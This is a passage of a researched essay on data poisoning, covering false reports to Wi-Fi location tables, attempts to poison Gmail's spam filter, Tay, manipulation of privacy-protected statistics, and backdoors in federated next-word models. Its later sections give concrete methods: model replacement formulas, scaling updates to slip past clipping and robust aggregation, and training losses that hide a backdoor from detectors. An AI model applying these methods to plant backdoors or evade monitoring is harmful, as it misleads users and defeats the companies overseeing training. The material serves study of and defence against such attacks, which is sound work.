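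Apple later built its own table, but *Surveilling the Masses with Wi-Fi-Based Positioning Systems* (2024) notes that Apple devices still find their position in essentially the same way. In *WILD Attack* (USENIX Security 2026), Zhu, Han and colleagues tested Apple's table and three others: Google's, the one behind the Chinese map service A-Map, and WiGLE, which volunteers compile. All four accepted false reports. New entries based on them appeared about as quickly as those based on true reports, which suggests that the companies could not tell the two apart.

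When true and false reports conflicted, Google replaced the correct location with the false one after 11 days, while Apple deleted the entry within three days. Neither company's table recovered for at least four weeks after the false reports stopped, whereas a false traffic jam on Waze would have disappeared within half an hour.

If the company deletes the entries, a phone may find no position from Wi-Fi. If it accepts the false ones, the phone may show the wrong place as if it were correct. In one test by Zhu and colleagues, the Uber app on an Android phone proposed a pickup point 5 km away. In another, a desktop computer without GPS received search results and advertisements for Tokyo. The researchers prefer deletion because users can tell that something is wrong, but they think Apple and A-Map delete entries too quickly. They also recommend holding back large or sudden changes in location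 until other evidence confirms them.

The researchers changed only the entries for their own access points and corrected them afterwards. They reported the weakness to all four services. Google began an internal review, Apple asked for more material and A-Map promised to consider the problem in future improvements. WiGLE replied that it rates each user's credibility and looks for large anomalies, though the researchers had succeeded with newly registered accounts.

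A company can easily correct a table once it knows which entry is wrong. A language model has no single entry to correct for a false sentence it was trained on, because the sentence's influence is spread over many parameters that also encode what the model learned from genuine text.

### Gmail's spam filter

The clearest case of a deliberate attack on a trained model involves Gmail's spam filter. Users can mark a message in their spam folder as not spam, and the filter can learn from that correction. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how some of the most advanced spammer groups exploited this by reporting huge numbers of their own messages as legitimate. If enough of these reports entered the training data, the filter would learn to let similar spam through.

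Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, counted at least four large attempts to poison the filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, and he presents such attempts as regular. They show that attackers want to poison models. He doesn't say how many accounts took part, whether the filter's decisions changed or how long any change lasted, so the attempts don't establish that attackers can succeed.

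Gmail also combined several methods, including a large linear classifier, a neural network, a system that tracked senders' reputations and others that Bursztein kept secret. An attacker who skewed one of them might still have failed to get spam delivered. Bursztein advises engineers to run a new version of a filter alongside the old one on the same mail, and to test it on a fixed set of known examples, before releasing it. Either check could reveal a large shift before it affected users.

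In laboratory experiments without such precautions, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. They could also stop a chosen person from receiving particular emails. But 1% of the messages used to train Gmail's filter would be an enormous number, and an attacker would still have to get past Google's checks on who sent the reports.

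Bursztein also describes hostile campaigns that used user feedback to attack legitimate services. In 2017, a group from the online forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app on Google's and Apple's app stores, hoping to push it down the rankings. He does not report how far it fell. Such ratings can keep lowering an app's average long after a campaign ends unless the store removes them or gives older ratings less weight. If the store also trains a recommendation model on these ratings, removing them from the average won't undo their effect on the model.

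### Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is probably the most famous example of users corrupting an AI system, but it is a doubtful example of data poisoning. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, and users soon had it posting racist and other offensive messages. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised that Friday (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

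Lee did not explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported that many people believed users told Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay both repeated what they wrote and learned it for later. If Tay only repeated the messages, its parameters need not have changed, and blocking the command would have fixed the problem. Microsoft would also have had to remove the messages' influence if Tay had learned from them. The attack was hostile and its effect was visible, but the public evidence does not establish that anyone poisoned the model.

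The same uncertainty applies to later claims that cite Tay. For example, Tolpegin and colleagues introduce the danger that malicious users pose to federated learning by saying that Tay learned offensive language from such users. Tay was not a federated model, and the researchers ran their own attacks in a simulation with 50 participants.

### Why a poisoned federated model might stay unknown

None of these incidents shows an attacker poisoning a federated model in live use. That is only weak evidence that nobody has done it, because the incidents were discovered in ways that would seldom reveal an attack on a model such as Gboard's.

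The effects of false data would be harder to recognise in a keyboard's suggestions than in a traffic map or a location lookup, because there is no correct suggestion to compare them with. Anyone using Google Maps could see that Weckert's street had turned red, and Zhu and colleagues could look up one access point and compare the result with its true location. Someone who noticed that a keyboard suggested "fraud" after a politician's name would have no way to tell whether the cause was poisoning, their own typing habits, a change in how people write or an ordinary fault in training.

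Google might not notice an attack on Gboard either. It could see which accounts were reporting spam as legitimate mail, but Gboard's privacy protections prevent that kind of check, and a targeted attack doesn't have to lower the model's overall accuracy.

Even a company that detects an attack generally has no duty to announce it, and publicity could encourage others to try. The attempts on Gmail's filter became public because Bursztein chose to describe them in a conference talk and a blog post. A successful attacker would have even less reason to disclose the attack, since the company could then withdraw the model.

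## How can a few fake users distort privacy-protected statistics?

An attacker needed more virtual cars than there were real ones on a busy road to control the speed that Waze displayed for it. Some other statistics that companies collect from phones are easier to distort. For these statistics, phones add random noise to their reports to protect their owners' privacy, and a fake phone that leaves out the noise can count as several genuine ones.

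Companies have used noisy reports to count popular words, emoji and browser homepages, and have used the results in their products. Apple, for example, recommended emoji that its count had found to be popular, according to Cao and colleagues. When Google searched for new Gboard words this way, an attacker who inflated the count of a made-up word could perhaps have added it to everyone's dictionary without sending any false sentences to the language model.

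### Randomised response

The idea comes from a survey technique that Stanley Warner published in 1965. Suppose a company wants to know how many people typed a new slang word this week. Each phone tosses a virtual coin. If it lands heads, the phone reports the true answer. If it lands tails, the phone tosses again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever its owner typed.

A phone answers "yes" with probability 3/4 if its owner typed the word and 1/4 if not. A "yes" therefore reveals little about any one person, because it may have come from the coin.

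The company can still estimate the total. Say that 1,000 of 10,000 owners typed the word. On average, 750 of their phones answer "yes", and so do 2,250 of the other 9,000, which makes 3,000 in all, or 30%. Let $p$ be the probability that the report of someone who has the item (a holder) supports it, and $q$ the probability that a non-holder's report does. If $s$ is the share of reports that support the item, the estimated share of holders is

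$$\hat{f} = \frac{s - q}{p - q}$$

In the example, this gives (0.30 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.10, which is correct.

This is called local differential privacy because each phone adds the noise before sending any data. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ now limits how much more likely any single report can be when a user has one item rather than another. With the coin, that factor is 3/4 divided by 1/4, so $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, or about 1.1.

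### The weight of a fake user

In the example, noise shrinks the difference between holders and non-holders from 100 percentage points to 50, so the company divides by $p - q$ to restore it. This division helps the attacker because it also magnifies the fake reports.

On average, an honest holder adds 1 to the estimated number of holders, and an honest non-holder adds 0. A fake phone that ignores the coin and always answers "yes" adds

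$$w = \frac{1 - q}{p - q}$$

With the coin, each fake "yes" adds 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5 to the estimate. If 100 fake phones join the 10,000 genuine ones and all answer "yes", the estimated number of phones that have the word rises from 1,000 to 1,150. If the fake phones had claimed to have the word but then tossed the coin as instructed, they would have added only 100.

Longer lists of items need other protocols, such as OUE, in which the phone sends a one or a zero for each word the company is counting. The digit for the user's own word is a one with probability $p = 1/2$, and each other digit is a one with probability $q = 1/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, $q$ is 0.269, so a fake phone has a weight of 0.731 / 0.231, or about 3.2.

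In another protocol, kRR, each phone reports one word from a list of $d$ words. It reports the user's own word with probability $p = e^{\varepsilon}/(d-1+e^{\varepsilon})$ and each other word with probability $q = 1/(d-1+e^{\varepsilon})$. For 100 words at $\varepsilon = 1$, these probabilities are 2.67% and 0.98%. The company has to magnify this difference of 1.69 percentage points, so one fake phone reporting a word counts as much as about 59 honest phones that hold it.

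The same calculation for other values of $\varepsilon$ gives these weights:

| $\varepsilon$ | Yes-or-no question | OUE | kRR with 100 items |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 154 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 59 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 16 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Each fake user can distort the statistics more when a protocol gives its users stronger privacy (a smaller $\varepsilon$). Cao and colleagues proved this for OUE, kRR and a third protocol, OLH.

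The kRR column probably overstates the danger, because a company with 100 items would have a good reason to choose another protocol. At $\varepsilon = 1$, kRR is the most accurate of the three only for lists of up to ten items, where a fake phone's weight is about 6. The conflict between privacy and security is also smaller when the privacy is weak. At $\varepsilon = 10$, which Gboard once used for new words, an attacker who skipped the noise would gain almost no extra weight on a yes-or-no question and would have a weight of 2 in OUE.

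### The maximal gain attack

An OUE report can support many words at once. Noise causes this by chance in honest reports, but an attacker can do it deliberately. In the maximal gain attack, developed by Cao and colleagues, the attacker sends the report that most increases the combined estimates for a set of chosen targets.

One test used US census data on about 390,000 people, with one of 102 cities as each person's item and $\varepsilon = 1$. An honest OUE report in this setting contains about 28 ones. A report with ones only for the ten target cities would look suspicious, so each fake user also puts ones in about 17 other places at random.

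Each fake user then adds 3.16 to the estimated count for each of the ten target cities, or 31.6 in total. If 5% of all users are fake, the total gain should be 0.05 × 31.6 = 1.58, and Cao and colleagues report the same figure. A gain of 1.58 means the cities' combined estimated share rose by 158 percentage points, which would be impossible for real shares.

With kRR, the gain was 2.72. A fake report can name only one city, but it counts as nearly 60 people in that city's estimate. It also slightly lowers the estimates for the other nine targets because it doesn't name them.

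OLH keeps reports short by sorting the items into a few groups. Each phone picks a sorting rule at random, then sends the rule and the group that contains its item, sometimes substituting a different group as noise. The report counts as support for every item in that group, so an attacker looks for a rule that puts all the targets in one group. With four groups and ten targets, only about one rule in 262,000 does so. Cao and colleagues had each fake user try 1,000 rules and send the best one, which produced a gain of 1.18.

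A company looking for new words may need to find only the most popular items, without estimating how common each one is. One protocol for doing this divides users into groups. The first group reports only the beginning of each item's code, and the server keeps the most common beginnings. The next group reports slightly longer beginnings that extend those, and so on until the codes are complete.

Fake users in every group can support the beginnings of the targets' codes. With 5% fake users, the attack put ten chosen items into the top 15 on all three datasets that Cao and colleagues tried. When the fake users claimed to have a target but added the usual noise, they could not promote a single item, even when they made up 10% of users. The attack succeeded here only when the fake users skipped the noise, though the value of $\varepsilon$ made almost no difference.

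A compromised share of 5% would still be very large for a popular service. At 0.1%, each OUE target would gain only 0.32 percentage points at $\varepsilon = 1$. In a survey of a million users, that share is only 1,000 accounts, which can cost a few cents each. Chance alone typically moves each estimate in such a survey by 0.19 points, so the company might not be able to distinguish the attack from noise, but the attacker might not achieve much either. With 100 million users, the random error falls to 0.019 points, while an attacker with 0.1% of accounts still adds 0.32 points. Collecting more data therefore reduces the random error but not the effect of an attacker who keeps the same share.

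### Changing a ranking

An attacker who only wants to change the ranking of items such as words can use fake users more efficiently. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (Zhan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes how to move chosen items up or down. To push a word down, the attacker uses fake users to support the words just below it until they overtake it. The attacker starts with the word that needs the fewest extra reports, then moves the remaining fake users to the next one.

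Strong privacy lets an attacker distort the rankings with fewer fake users, because noise hides most of the difference between popular and unpopular items. In one test with kRR, 100,000 simulated users each held one of 100 items, with $\varepsilon = 1$. After the phones had added noise, the ten target items each received about 1,000 reports, and the most popular item received only 109 more. An attacker with 5,000 fake users added 500 reports to each target, which lifted all ten to the top. Adding 109 reports to each would take only about 1,100 fake users, plus some more to allow for chance.

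The attacker doesn't need to know the true counts. Zhan and colleagues found that attackers who had only the noisy estimates the company might publish achieved at least 90% of the effect possible with the true counts. Those who knew only the ranking and approximate range of the counts achieved at least 80%. A public list of trending words could therefore give an attacker most of the information needed to change the next list.

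### Filtering out fake reports

Cao and colleagues tested three countermeasures to their attack. The simplest, normalisation, adjusts the estimates so that none is negative and they add up to 100%. This rules out impossible results such as a gain of 158 percentage points, but the targeted items can still end up with a large share of the total. Normalisation also can't protect a ranking, because it keeps the items in the same order.

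The second countermeasure searches for groups of items that appear together in too many reports. At $\varepsilon = 1$, only a few in a million honest OUE reports support any particular ten cities. If one report in twenty supports the same ten, the company can discard those reports as fake.

With ten targets and 5% fake users in the census test, the two countermeasures left the following gains:

| Protocol | No defence | Normalisation | Detection | Both |
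|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| kRR | 2.72 | 0.43 | not applicable | not applicable |
| OUE | 1.58 | 0.46 | about 0 | about 0 |
| OLH | 1.18 | 0.43 | 1.18 | 0.43 |

Detection can't work for kRR because every report, honest or fake, contains only one item. It failed for OLH because each fake user's rule grouped only some of the targets together, so no set of ten appeared often enough to be detected. Even with both defences, the ten targets in OLH gained a combined 43 percentage points.

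An attacker can use the same trick against OUE by having each fake user support a different random selection of the ten targets. The gain is smaller, but the fake users escape detection. Detection in OUE also failed when the attacker had no more than two targets or when at most 0.1% of users were fake. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered 0.1% the realistic maximum for data poisoning, so the almost perfect result in the table is little evidence of how well detection would work against an attack of plausible size.

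The third countermeasure is for attacks with a single target, which leave no suspicious group to find. Fake reports contain random filler in place of a real person's item, so they support other popular items slightly less often than honest reports do. The company may be able to identify the target by comparing the reports that support each popular item. The method worked better with more fake users, but it cannot identify them.

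Restricting the sorting rules would make the attack on OLH harder, but it would also weaken users' privacy. A dishonest company could choose a rule that put every item in its own group, so each report would reveal much more about the sender's item.

Researchers have since tried to repair the estimates without identifying the fake users. One method, LDPRecover, estimates how much the fake reports added and subtracts it. Zhan and colleagues found that it only slightly reduced the effect of their ranking attack, because a correction can bring two estimates closer together without restoring their correct order. It gave only partial protection even when they told the server which items the attacker was targeting. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Graphs* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes similar difficulty defending statistics about connections between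 people in a social network.

In *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine several defences. The server removes false reports when it can identify them. When the attack is too well hidden for that, the server tests the data as a whole for signs of an attack. Neither step needs additional data or prior knowledge of the attack. A warning is useful to a company that can do without a week's list of new words, but it doesn't recover the true list.

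### A limit for all such protocols

Cheu, Smith and Ullman proved in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (2021) that no filter can entirely remove the attacker's advantage in any protocol where each phone adds its own noise and sends a report without further exchanges with the server.

For a yes-or-no question, their argument starts from the fact that any such protocol is equivalent to drawing messages from two piles. A phone whose true answer is "yes" usually draws from the first pile but sometimes, because of the noise, from the second. A phone whose true answer is "no" does the reverse. The attacker's phones always draw from the first pile. An honest phone could have sent any of their messages, and the full set of reports looks like an honest survey of a population with more people whose true answer is "yes", so the company can't reliably distinguish the two cases, however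 it analyses the reports.

If the attacker controls $m$ of $n$ phones and $\varepsilon$ is small, the resulting error is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{m}{n}$$

An attacker who falsified the phones' data but still added the noise as intended could shift the result by about $m/n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, skipping the noise lets the attacker shift the result roughly ten times as far.

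Longer lists are more vulnerable if the company wants to estimate the whole distribution accurately. Cheu and colleagues showed that, for $d$ items, the unavoidable error grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon$. No protocol can guarantee a useful estimate once the compromised share of users reaches the order of $\varepsilon/\sqrt{d}$, which they call the breakdown point. For the smaller Gboard vocabulary of 10,000 words and $\varepsilon = 1$, the formula gives 1%, but it omits constant factors, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

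They also measured breakdown points in simulations with 200,000 users and $\varepsilon = 1$. They added up the errors in all the estimated shares and treated a total of 0.5 as the breakdown point. The total can be at most 2 if the estimates are valid shares. In one protocol, the server gives each phone a random pattern and the phone returns a single bit. Under this protocol, an attacker needed to control about 18% of the users to reach the breakdown point with four items, and about 5% with 32 items. If the percentage kept falling in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of items, it would be about 0.3% for 10,000 items.

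Letting the phones choose the random patterns did not affect accuracy when all users were honest. But it reduced the breakdown point to about 7% for four items and far below 1% for 32, because the attacker could choose the patterns too. A company that compares protocols only by their accuracy with honest users could therefore pick a very fragile one.

### Taking the noise off the phone

The proof assumes that an attacker can choose what a phone sends. If the company can make every phone add the noise correctly, a fake user can only lie about the data and has no more influence than one real user. Attestation helps by checking that the app is unmodified and so adds the noise correctly, though a compromised operating system could still get around it.

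Cryptography can provide another check. Zhan and colleagues mention protocols by Song and colleagues in which phones must prove they have not forged certain parts of their reports. Cheu and colleagues describe older methods that require some back-and-forth between the phone and the server and could limit an attacker to supplying false inputs. These methods would not make the statistics more accurate, because honest phones would still add as much noise.

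Cheu and colleagues preferred systems that add noise only after combining the reports. The server then doesn't need to amplify a faint signal, so a fake user can't gain extra influence by sending a report without noise. Google counts new Gboard words this way on trusted hardware, and its newer statistics on Android's safety features use a form of secure aggregation.

A partial alternative is to shuffle the reports so that the company can't tell who sent which one. Phones then need to add less noise for the same privacy, but Cao and colleagues point out that their attack still works if the phones add any noise themselves. *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (2026) describes a design with trusted processors that prevents fake users from forging noisy reports, so they can only lie about their data.

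Zhan and colleagues list Google's Chrome browser, Apple's iOS and Microsoft's Windows 10 as using local differential privacy, in which the user's device adds the noise. The accounts they cite date from 2014 and 2017, so they show that the companies used it then, but not whether they still do.

Moving the noise from phones to trusted hardware doesn't necessarily increase the number of fake phones an attacker needs. Suppose a million phones report words through OUE at $\varepsilon = 1$. The random error in each word's count is about 1,900 people. To avoid listing words that appear popular by chance, the company might require an estimate of at least 5,800, three times that error. About 1,800 fake phones could get a made-up word onto the list. With trusted hardware, the error can be far smaller, so the company might accept any word uploaded by 200 phones, and an attacker would need only 200 fake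 ones. Google uses this precision to find rare Indonesian words, but it could also help an attacker introduce a false one. Google could set a higher threshold, but it would then miss more genuine rare words.

Hiding individual reports also makes suspicious patterns harder to find. A program in trusted hardware could search for them before releasing the totals, if the company included that search in the approved code. With secure aggregation, even the server's program can read only the sum, so a forged report could add 1,000 to a count instead of 1 unless the system makes each phone prove that its hidden number is within the permitted range.

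## How can one phone change a model shared by millions?

If the server simply averages the updates it receives, an attacker can use one phone to send an update large enough to outweigh all the others and largely determine the next global model. To do this, the attacker must control the phone's training software. A phone that runs the genuine software on false text has far less influence.

Researchers test these attacks by simulating the server and all the phones on a few computers. The results depend heavily on the number of simulated phones and the share that are malicious, and both differ greatly between experiments.

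### False examples and honest software

In label flipping, the attacker keeps genuine training examples but changes the answers attached to them. They might, for example, relabel every photo of a dog as a cat. For a keyboard model, the answer is the next word, so the attacker can change it by typing "fraud" after a politician's surname in place of the word that belongs there.

Tolpegin and colleagues measured the effect of label flipping when every client runs the training software correctly. They divided 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object at random among 50 clients. In each of 200 rounds, the server chose five clients, and each trained once through its own pictures. The malicious clients relabelled all their dogs as cats. Without an attack, the model recognised about 69% of the dogs in a separate set of test pictures. The losses below are averages over ten runs:

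| Malicious clients out of 50 | Compromised share | Fall in dogs recognised (percentage points) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2% | 0 |
| 2 | 4% | 3.2 |
| 5 | 10% | 7.9 |
| 10 | 20% | 25.4 |
| 15 | 30% | 49.5 |
| 20 | 40% | 69.2 |

A single malicious client achieved nothing. When there were 20, the model no longer recognised any dogs, but its accuracy across all ten kinds of object fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, so an engineer who watched only the overall figure might have missed the attack.

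An attacker can't easily tell which labels are best to flip. The unpoisoned model mistook dogs for cats 200 times in the test and aeroplanes for birds only 16 times, but relabelling aeroplanes as birds usually did more damage.

When the final training round included at least one malicious client, the share of targeted pictures that the model recognised was on average 12 percentage points lower than when the round included none. Attackers who controlled at least 10% of the clients also did more harm if they made those clients available more often than the honest ones.

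Small rounds exaggerate these swings. In a round of five, one malicious client supplies a fifth of the average, and a round sometimes includes several by chance. In a Gboard round of 6,500 phones, the malicious share would nearly always be close to the share among all available phones.

Unmodified training software limits the attack because the attacker can choose the text but can't set the size of the update. A next-word model gives every word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the model gives the typed word a probability of $p$, the training step raises that word's score in proportion to $1 - p$. For a word with a probability of 0.001, this factor is 0.999, and it can never exceed 1, however absurd the sentence. Once the phone's copy of the model gives the word a probability of 0.9, the factor is only 0.1, so typing the same false sentence thousands of times has less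 and less effect.

The software also sets how far each step moves the parameters and how many times it goes through the stored text. The server then averages the phone's update with thousands of others. Many of those updates move the parameters the opposite way if the phones' owners have typed the same surname before ordinary words. If few other people type a phrase, the other updates counteract it less.

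### Replacing the whole model

An attacker who modifies the software can ignore these limits and send any numbers. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed how to choose those numbers so that the attacker's model survives the averaging, using a method called model replacement.

Take one parameter and a round of 100 phones. The 99 honest phones each send +0.01, and the attacker wants the average to be −1. The total must therefore be −100. The honest phones contribute +0.99, so the attacker sends −100.99:

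$$\frac{99 \times 0.01 - 100.99}{100} = \frac{-100}{100} = -1$$

The attacker doesn't know what the honest phones will send, but this hardly matters. Sending −100 would give an average of −0.9901.

The same calculation works for all the parameters at once. Let $X$ be the model that the attacker wants everyone to receive and $\Delta_a$ the update that the attacker sends. The new global model should equal $X$:

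$$\theta_t + \frac{\eta_s}{m}\left(\Delta_a + \sum_{\text{honest}} \Delta_i\right) = X$$

Solving for the attacker's update gives

$$\Delta_a = \frac{m}{\eta_s}(X - \theta_t) - \sum_{\text{honest}} \Delta_i \approx \frac{m}{\eta_s}(X - \theta_t)$$

The approximation leaves out the honest updates, which largely cancel late in training because they mostly reflect individual habits and point in different directions. If the server applies the full average ($\eta_s = 1$), the attacker multiplies the desired change by the number of phones in the round, which would be 6,500 for a Gboard round.

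An attacker who doesn't know the right multiplier can start low, raise it each time the server selects the phone, and check whether the backdoor appears in the next global model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the backdoor often worked even when the multiplier was too small to replace the model completely, and that a multiplier that was too large did not ruin the model's accuracy on its ordinary task.

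The change in the example is extreme, but a real attacker would choose an $X$ close to the existing model, because a backdoor requires only small changes. The server's total could then look normal, even though the attacker's update is 100 times larger than the change it causes. Secure aggregation makes the attack harder to detect because the server sees only the total and not the individual updates.

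Some servers also give more weight to phones that report more training examples, so an attacker could gain influence by exaggerating that number. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a set of standardised tests of backdoor attacks, gives every client equal weight to rule this out.

### A backdoor in a word predictor

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on a next-word prediction model similar to a phone keyboard's. They used a month of Reddit posts and treated each of 83,293 users as a separate client. These users averaged 247 posts each. The model had 10 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,000 words. The server chose 100 clients at random in each round.

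The attacker wanted the model to suggest a chosen word after a certain phrase, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". Other backdoors promoted a brand or a bank.

A malicious client prepared its update as follows:

1. It started from the current global model.
2. It took sequences of ordinary text and replaced the end of each with the trigger phrase and the chosen word. The varied beginnings taught the model to react to the phrase in any context.
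3. It trained the model to predict only that last word. Honest clients train on every word, but this would have changed parameters that the backdoor didn't need.
4. It took steps a tenth of the normal size and went through the text ten times instead of twice, which kept the new model close to the old one.
5. It multiplied the change by 100 and sent it.

In the first test, the server selected one malicious client in one round. That client made up 1% of the clients in the round and about 0.001% of all clients. The next global model completed the trigger phrase with the attacker's word almost 100% of the time, and its accuracy on other text did not change. The backdoor then faded at a rate that depended on the phrase. When the malicious client trained normally on false text instead, the attack failed.

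The researchers also planted ten backdoors with a single update. Each worked at least 90% of the time in the next model, and ordinary accuracy fell by less than 1%.

In a longer test, the server chose clients at random in each of 100 rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that an attacker who controlled eight clients, or 0.01% of the total, achieved an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. The model predicted ordinary words correctly at most 20% of the time, so the planted suggestion was more reliable than the genuine ones. The server would have selected one of the eight clients only about once in those 100 rounds, so a single successful round must account for most of the effect.

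Attackers who trained normally on false text needed about 2,080 clients, or 2.5% of the total, for a similar result. The paper's introduction gives the number as 400, or about 0.5%. By either figure, forging updates cut the number of clients needed by a factor of at least 50.

Later experiments have confirmed that plain averaging is vulnerable. Dao and colleagues repeated the Reddit attack with the same number of clients, 10% of them malicious. The backdoor worked more than 95% of the time during the attack and for 200 rounds afterwards. But an average round included ten malicious clients, so the test isn't evidence that one phone would be enough.

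Their image tests also showed that a server can easily block the original method by clipping updates, which limits their size. In one test, ten of the 100 clients were malicious, and all ten sent enlarged updates in a single round. The backdoor succeeded 99.4% of the time when the server simply averaged the updates and never when it clipped them. Gboard's differentially private training includes clipping, so one phone could not replace its model in this way. In Google's newer system, trusted hardware computes the updates, so a phone has none to enlarge.

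### Updates that look normal

An attacker facing a size limit can shrink the forged update until it just fits. If $S$ is the largest permitted size, the attacker sends

$$\Delta_a = S \cdot \frac{X - \theta_t}{\lVert X - \theta_t \rVert}$$

where $\lVert X - \theta_t \rVert$ is the size of the desired change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the parameters. The direction stays the same, but one phone now moves the model no further than an honest phone could. The attacker has to make up for this with more phones.

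Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this attack against clipping with added noise, using rounds of 1,000 clients. When 50 of the clients (5%) were malicious, the attack still worked well for some trigger phrases. For five of the ten phrases, the backdoored model differed from the existing one by more than the limit used in part of the test. Backdoors with rare trigger words and common target words required smaller changes.

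A robust aggregation rule considers more than the size of updates and excludes those that differ too much from the rest. However, people write about different things in different ways, so honest updates already vary widely, and an attacker can keep a malicious update within that normal range.

Suppose the honest updates to one parameter average 0.01 and have a standard deviation of 0.05, which measures how widely they spread. If the values follow a bell curve, about one honest phone in six sends −0.04 or less. In a round of 100 phones, 20 malicious ones all send exactly −0.04. The average becomes

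$$\frac{80 \times 0.01 + 20 \times (-0.04)}{100} = 0$$

The attackers have cancelled everything the honest phones learned about this parameter without sending any unusual values. Taking the median, the middle value when all the updates are in order, would not help. The 20 low values would lower the median from 0.01 to about −0.006, which would move the model slightly in the wrong direction.

This attack depends on many phones taking part. If only one phone in 1,000 sent −0.04, the average would fall from 0.01 to 0.00995. It would take many rounds before anyone noticed a difference, if anyone ever did.

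To choose a convincing value, the attacker needs to know how honest updates vary. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes the usual approach, in which a compromised phone uses genuine data to estimate the average honest update, shifts that estimate in a harmful direction, and passes the result to the other compromised phones. They all then send nearly the same update.

Another way to find a harmful direction is gradient ascent, which is normal training with one sign reversed. The phone normally subtracts the slopes of the prediction error to make its predictions better. The attacker adds them:

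$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla \ell(\theta)$$

After several of these steps on genuine sentences, the phone's copy predicts them much worse. The attacker then rescales the change to the size of a typical legitimate update, using the same formula as for a size limit, so a server that checks only size doesn't detect the attack.

If the honest updates largely cancel out, 10% of the phones can reverse the work of the other 90% with updates of equal size. Suppose each update has length 1, but the average of the honest updates has length only 0.1. The honest phones then move the model forward by 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the malicious updates all point in exactly the opposite direction, they move it back by 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and the model gets slightly worse. In practice, the attacker wouldn't match the opposite direction so exactly, and a rule that compared directions might detect a group of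 nearly identical updates.

For a backdoor, the attacker can include the disguise in the training itself. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had the malicious client minimise

$$\alpha\,\ell_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{unusual}}$$

The first term measures errors on ordinary text and on the backdoor. The second measures how suspicious the model would look to the server's detector, for example by its distance from the current global model. A lower $\alpha$ makes the model harder to detect but usually weakens the backdoor. The method assumes that the attacker knows which detector the server uses.

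Some robust aggregation rules can help the attacker. Krum compares all the updates in a round and keeps only the one closest to its neighbours. An attacker can submit nearly identical backdoored models from several phones and keep them close to the existing global model, where Krum is most likely to choose one. Krum then adopts that model without averaging it with the others, so the attacker doesn't have to enlarge the update.

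Dao and colleagues later found that Krum's performance depended on the attack. In a test with 100 clients, ten of them malicious, the server chose clients at random and the attackers used a fixed patch of pixels as the trigger. The backdoor succeeded 5.1% of the time under Krum, compared with 58.2% under plain averaging. When the attackers all sent enlarged updates in a single round instead, the backdoor succeeded 75.8% of the time. The enlarged updates resembled one another more than the honest ones did, so Krum tended to select them.

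Attackers may not need a special disguise to get past simpler rules for combining updates. In the test with randomly chosen clients, the malicious clients did not enlarge their updates. The backdoor still succeeded 59.5% of the time when the server used the median, and 82.6% of the time when it used a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging.

### Dividing the work

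An attacker who controls several phones has more chances of selection, and phones selected in the same round can split one large update between them. In the example with a target average of −1, the updates from ten malicious phones and 90 honest ones would need to total −100. The honest phones contribute +0.9, so each malicious phone sends −10.09, instead of the −100.99 needed from a single malicious phone. The amount by which each malicious phone has to multiply the desired change depends on the malicious share of the round. If that share is 10%, the factor is about ten, whether there are ten malicious phones in a round of 100 or 650 in a Gboard round of 6,500.

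Attackers can also split the trigger among several clients. In a distributed backdoor attack, four malicious clients might each train on a different quarter of a pixel pattern, and the finished model responds to the whole pattern. Since 2020, many researchers have reported that splitting the trigger makes a backdoor stronger, longer lasting and harder to detect.

*SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a systematic review with its own experiments, attributes most of the benefit of splitting a trigger to the extra attackers involved. The original comparison set four attackers, each with a quarter of the trigger, against one attacker with all of it. The four attackers also submitted more poisoned updates, so the comparison could not separate the effect of the split from that of the extra attackers. None of the 19 studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed had separated the two.

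The researchers added the missing case, in which four attackers all use the complete trigger. Their simulations used small images and 100 clients, with ten in each round. Going from one attacker to four (from 1% to 4% of clients) raised the backdoor's success rate by 7.5 to 64.6 percentage points across all sets of conditions in the main experiment. Splitting the trigger among the same four attackers mattered less, changing the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when the researchers tuned both versions equally.

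A repeat of the original experiment shows how the mistake arose. After 100 rounds of honest training, the split backdoor had kept 8.5 points more of its success than the backdoor of a single attacker who sent one update, which matched the advantage reported earlier. But the backdoor of four attackers with the complete trigger had kept 22.8 points more than the single attacker's. One attacker who sent four updates did almost as well as the four.

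Splitting the trigger helped when the pieces were in the four corners of the image, but not in the original layout, where they were close together. The clients also failed to create a backdoor that responded only to the whole trigger. In the typical model trained on pieces, the most effective piece worked 86% as often as the complete pattern, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete pattern. A company that found the full trigger and removed its effect would therefore need to check the pieces as well. These findings come from patches in images and may not carry over to phrases in text.

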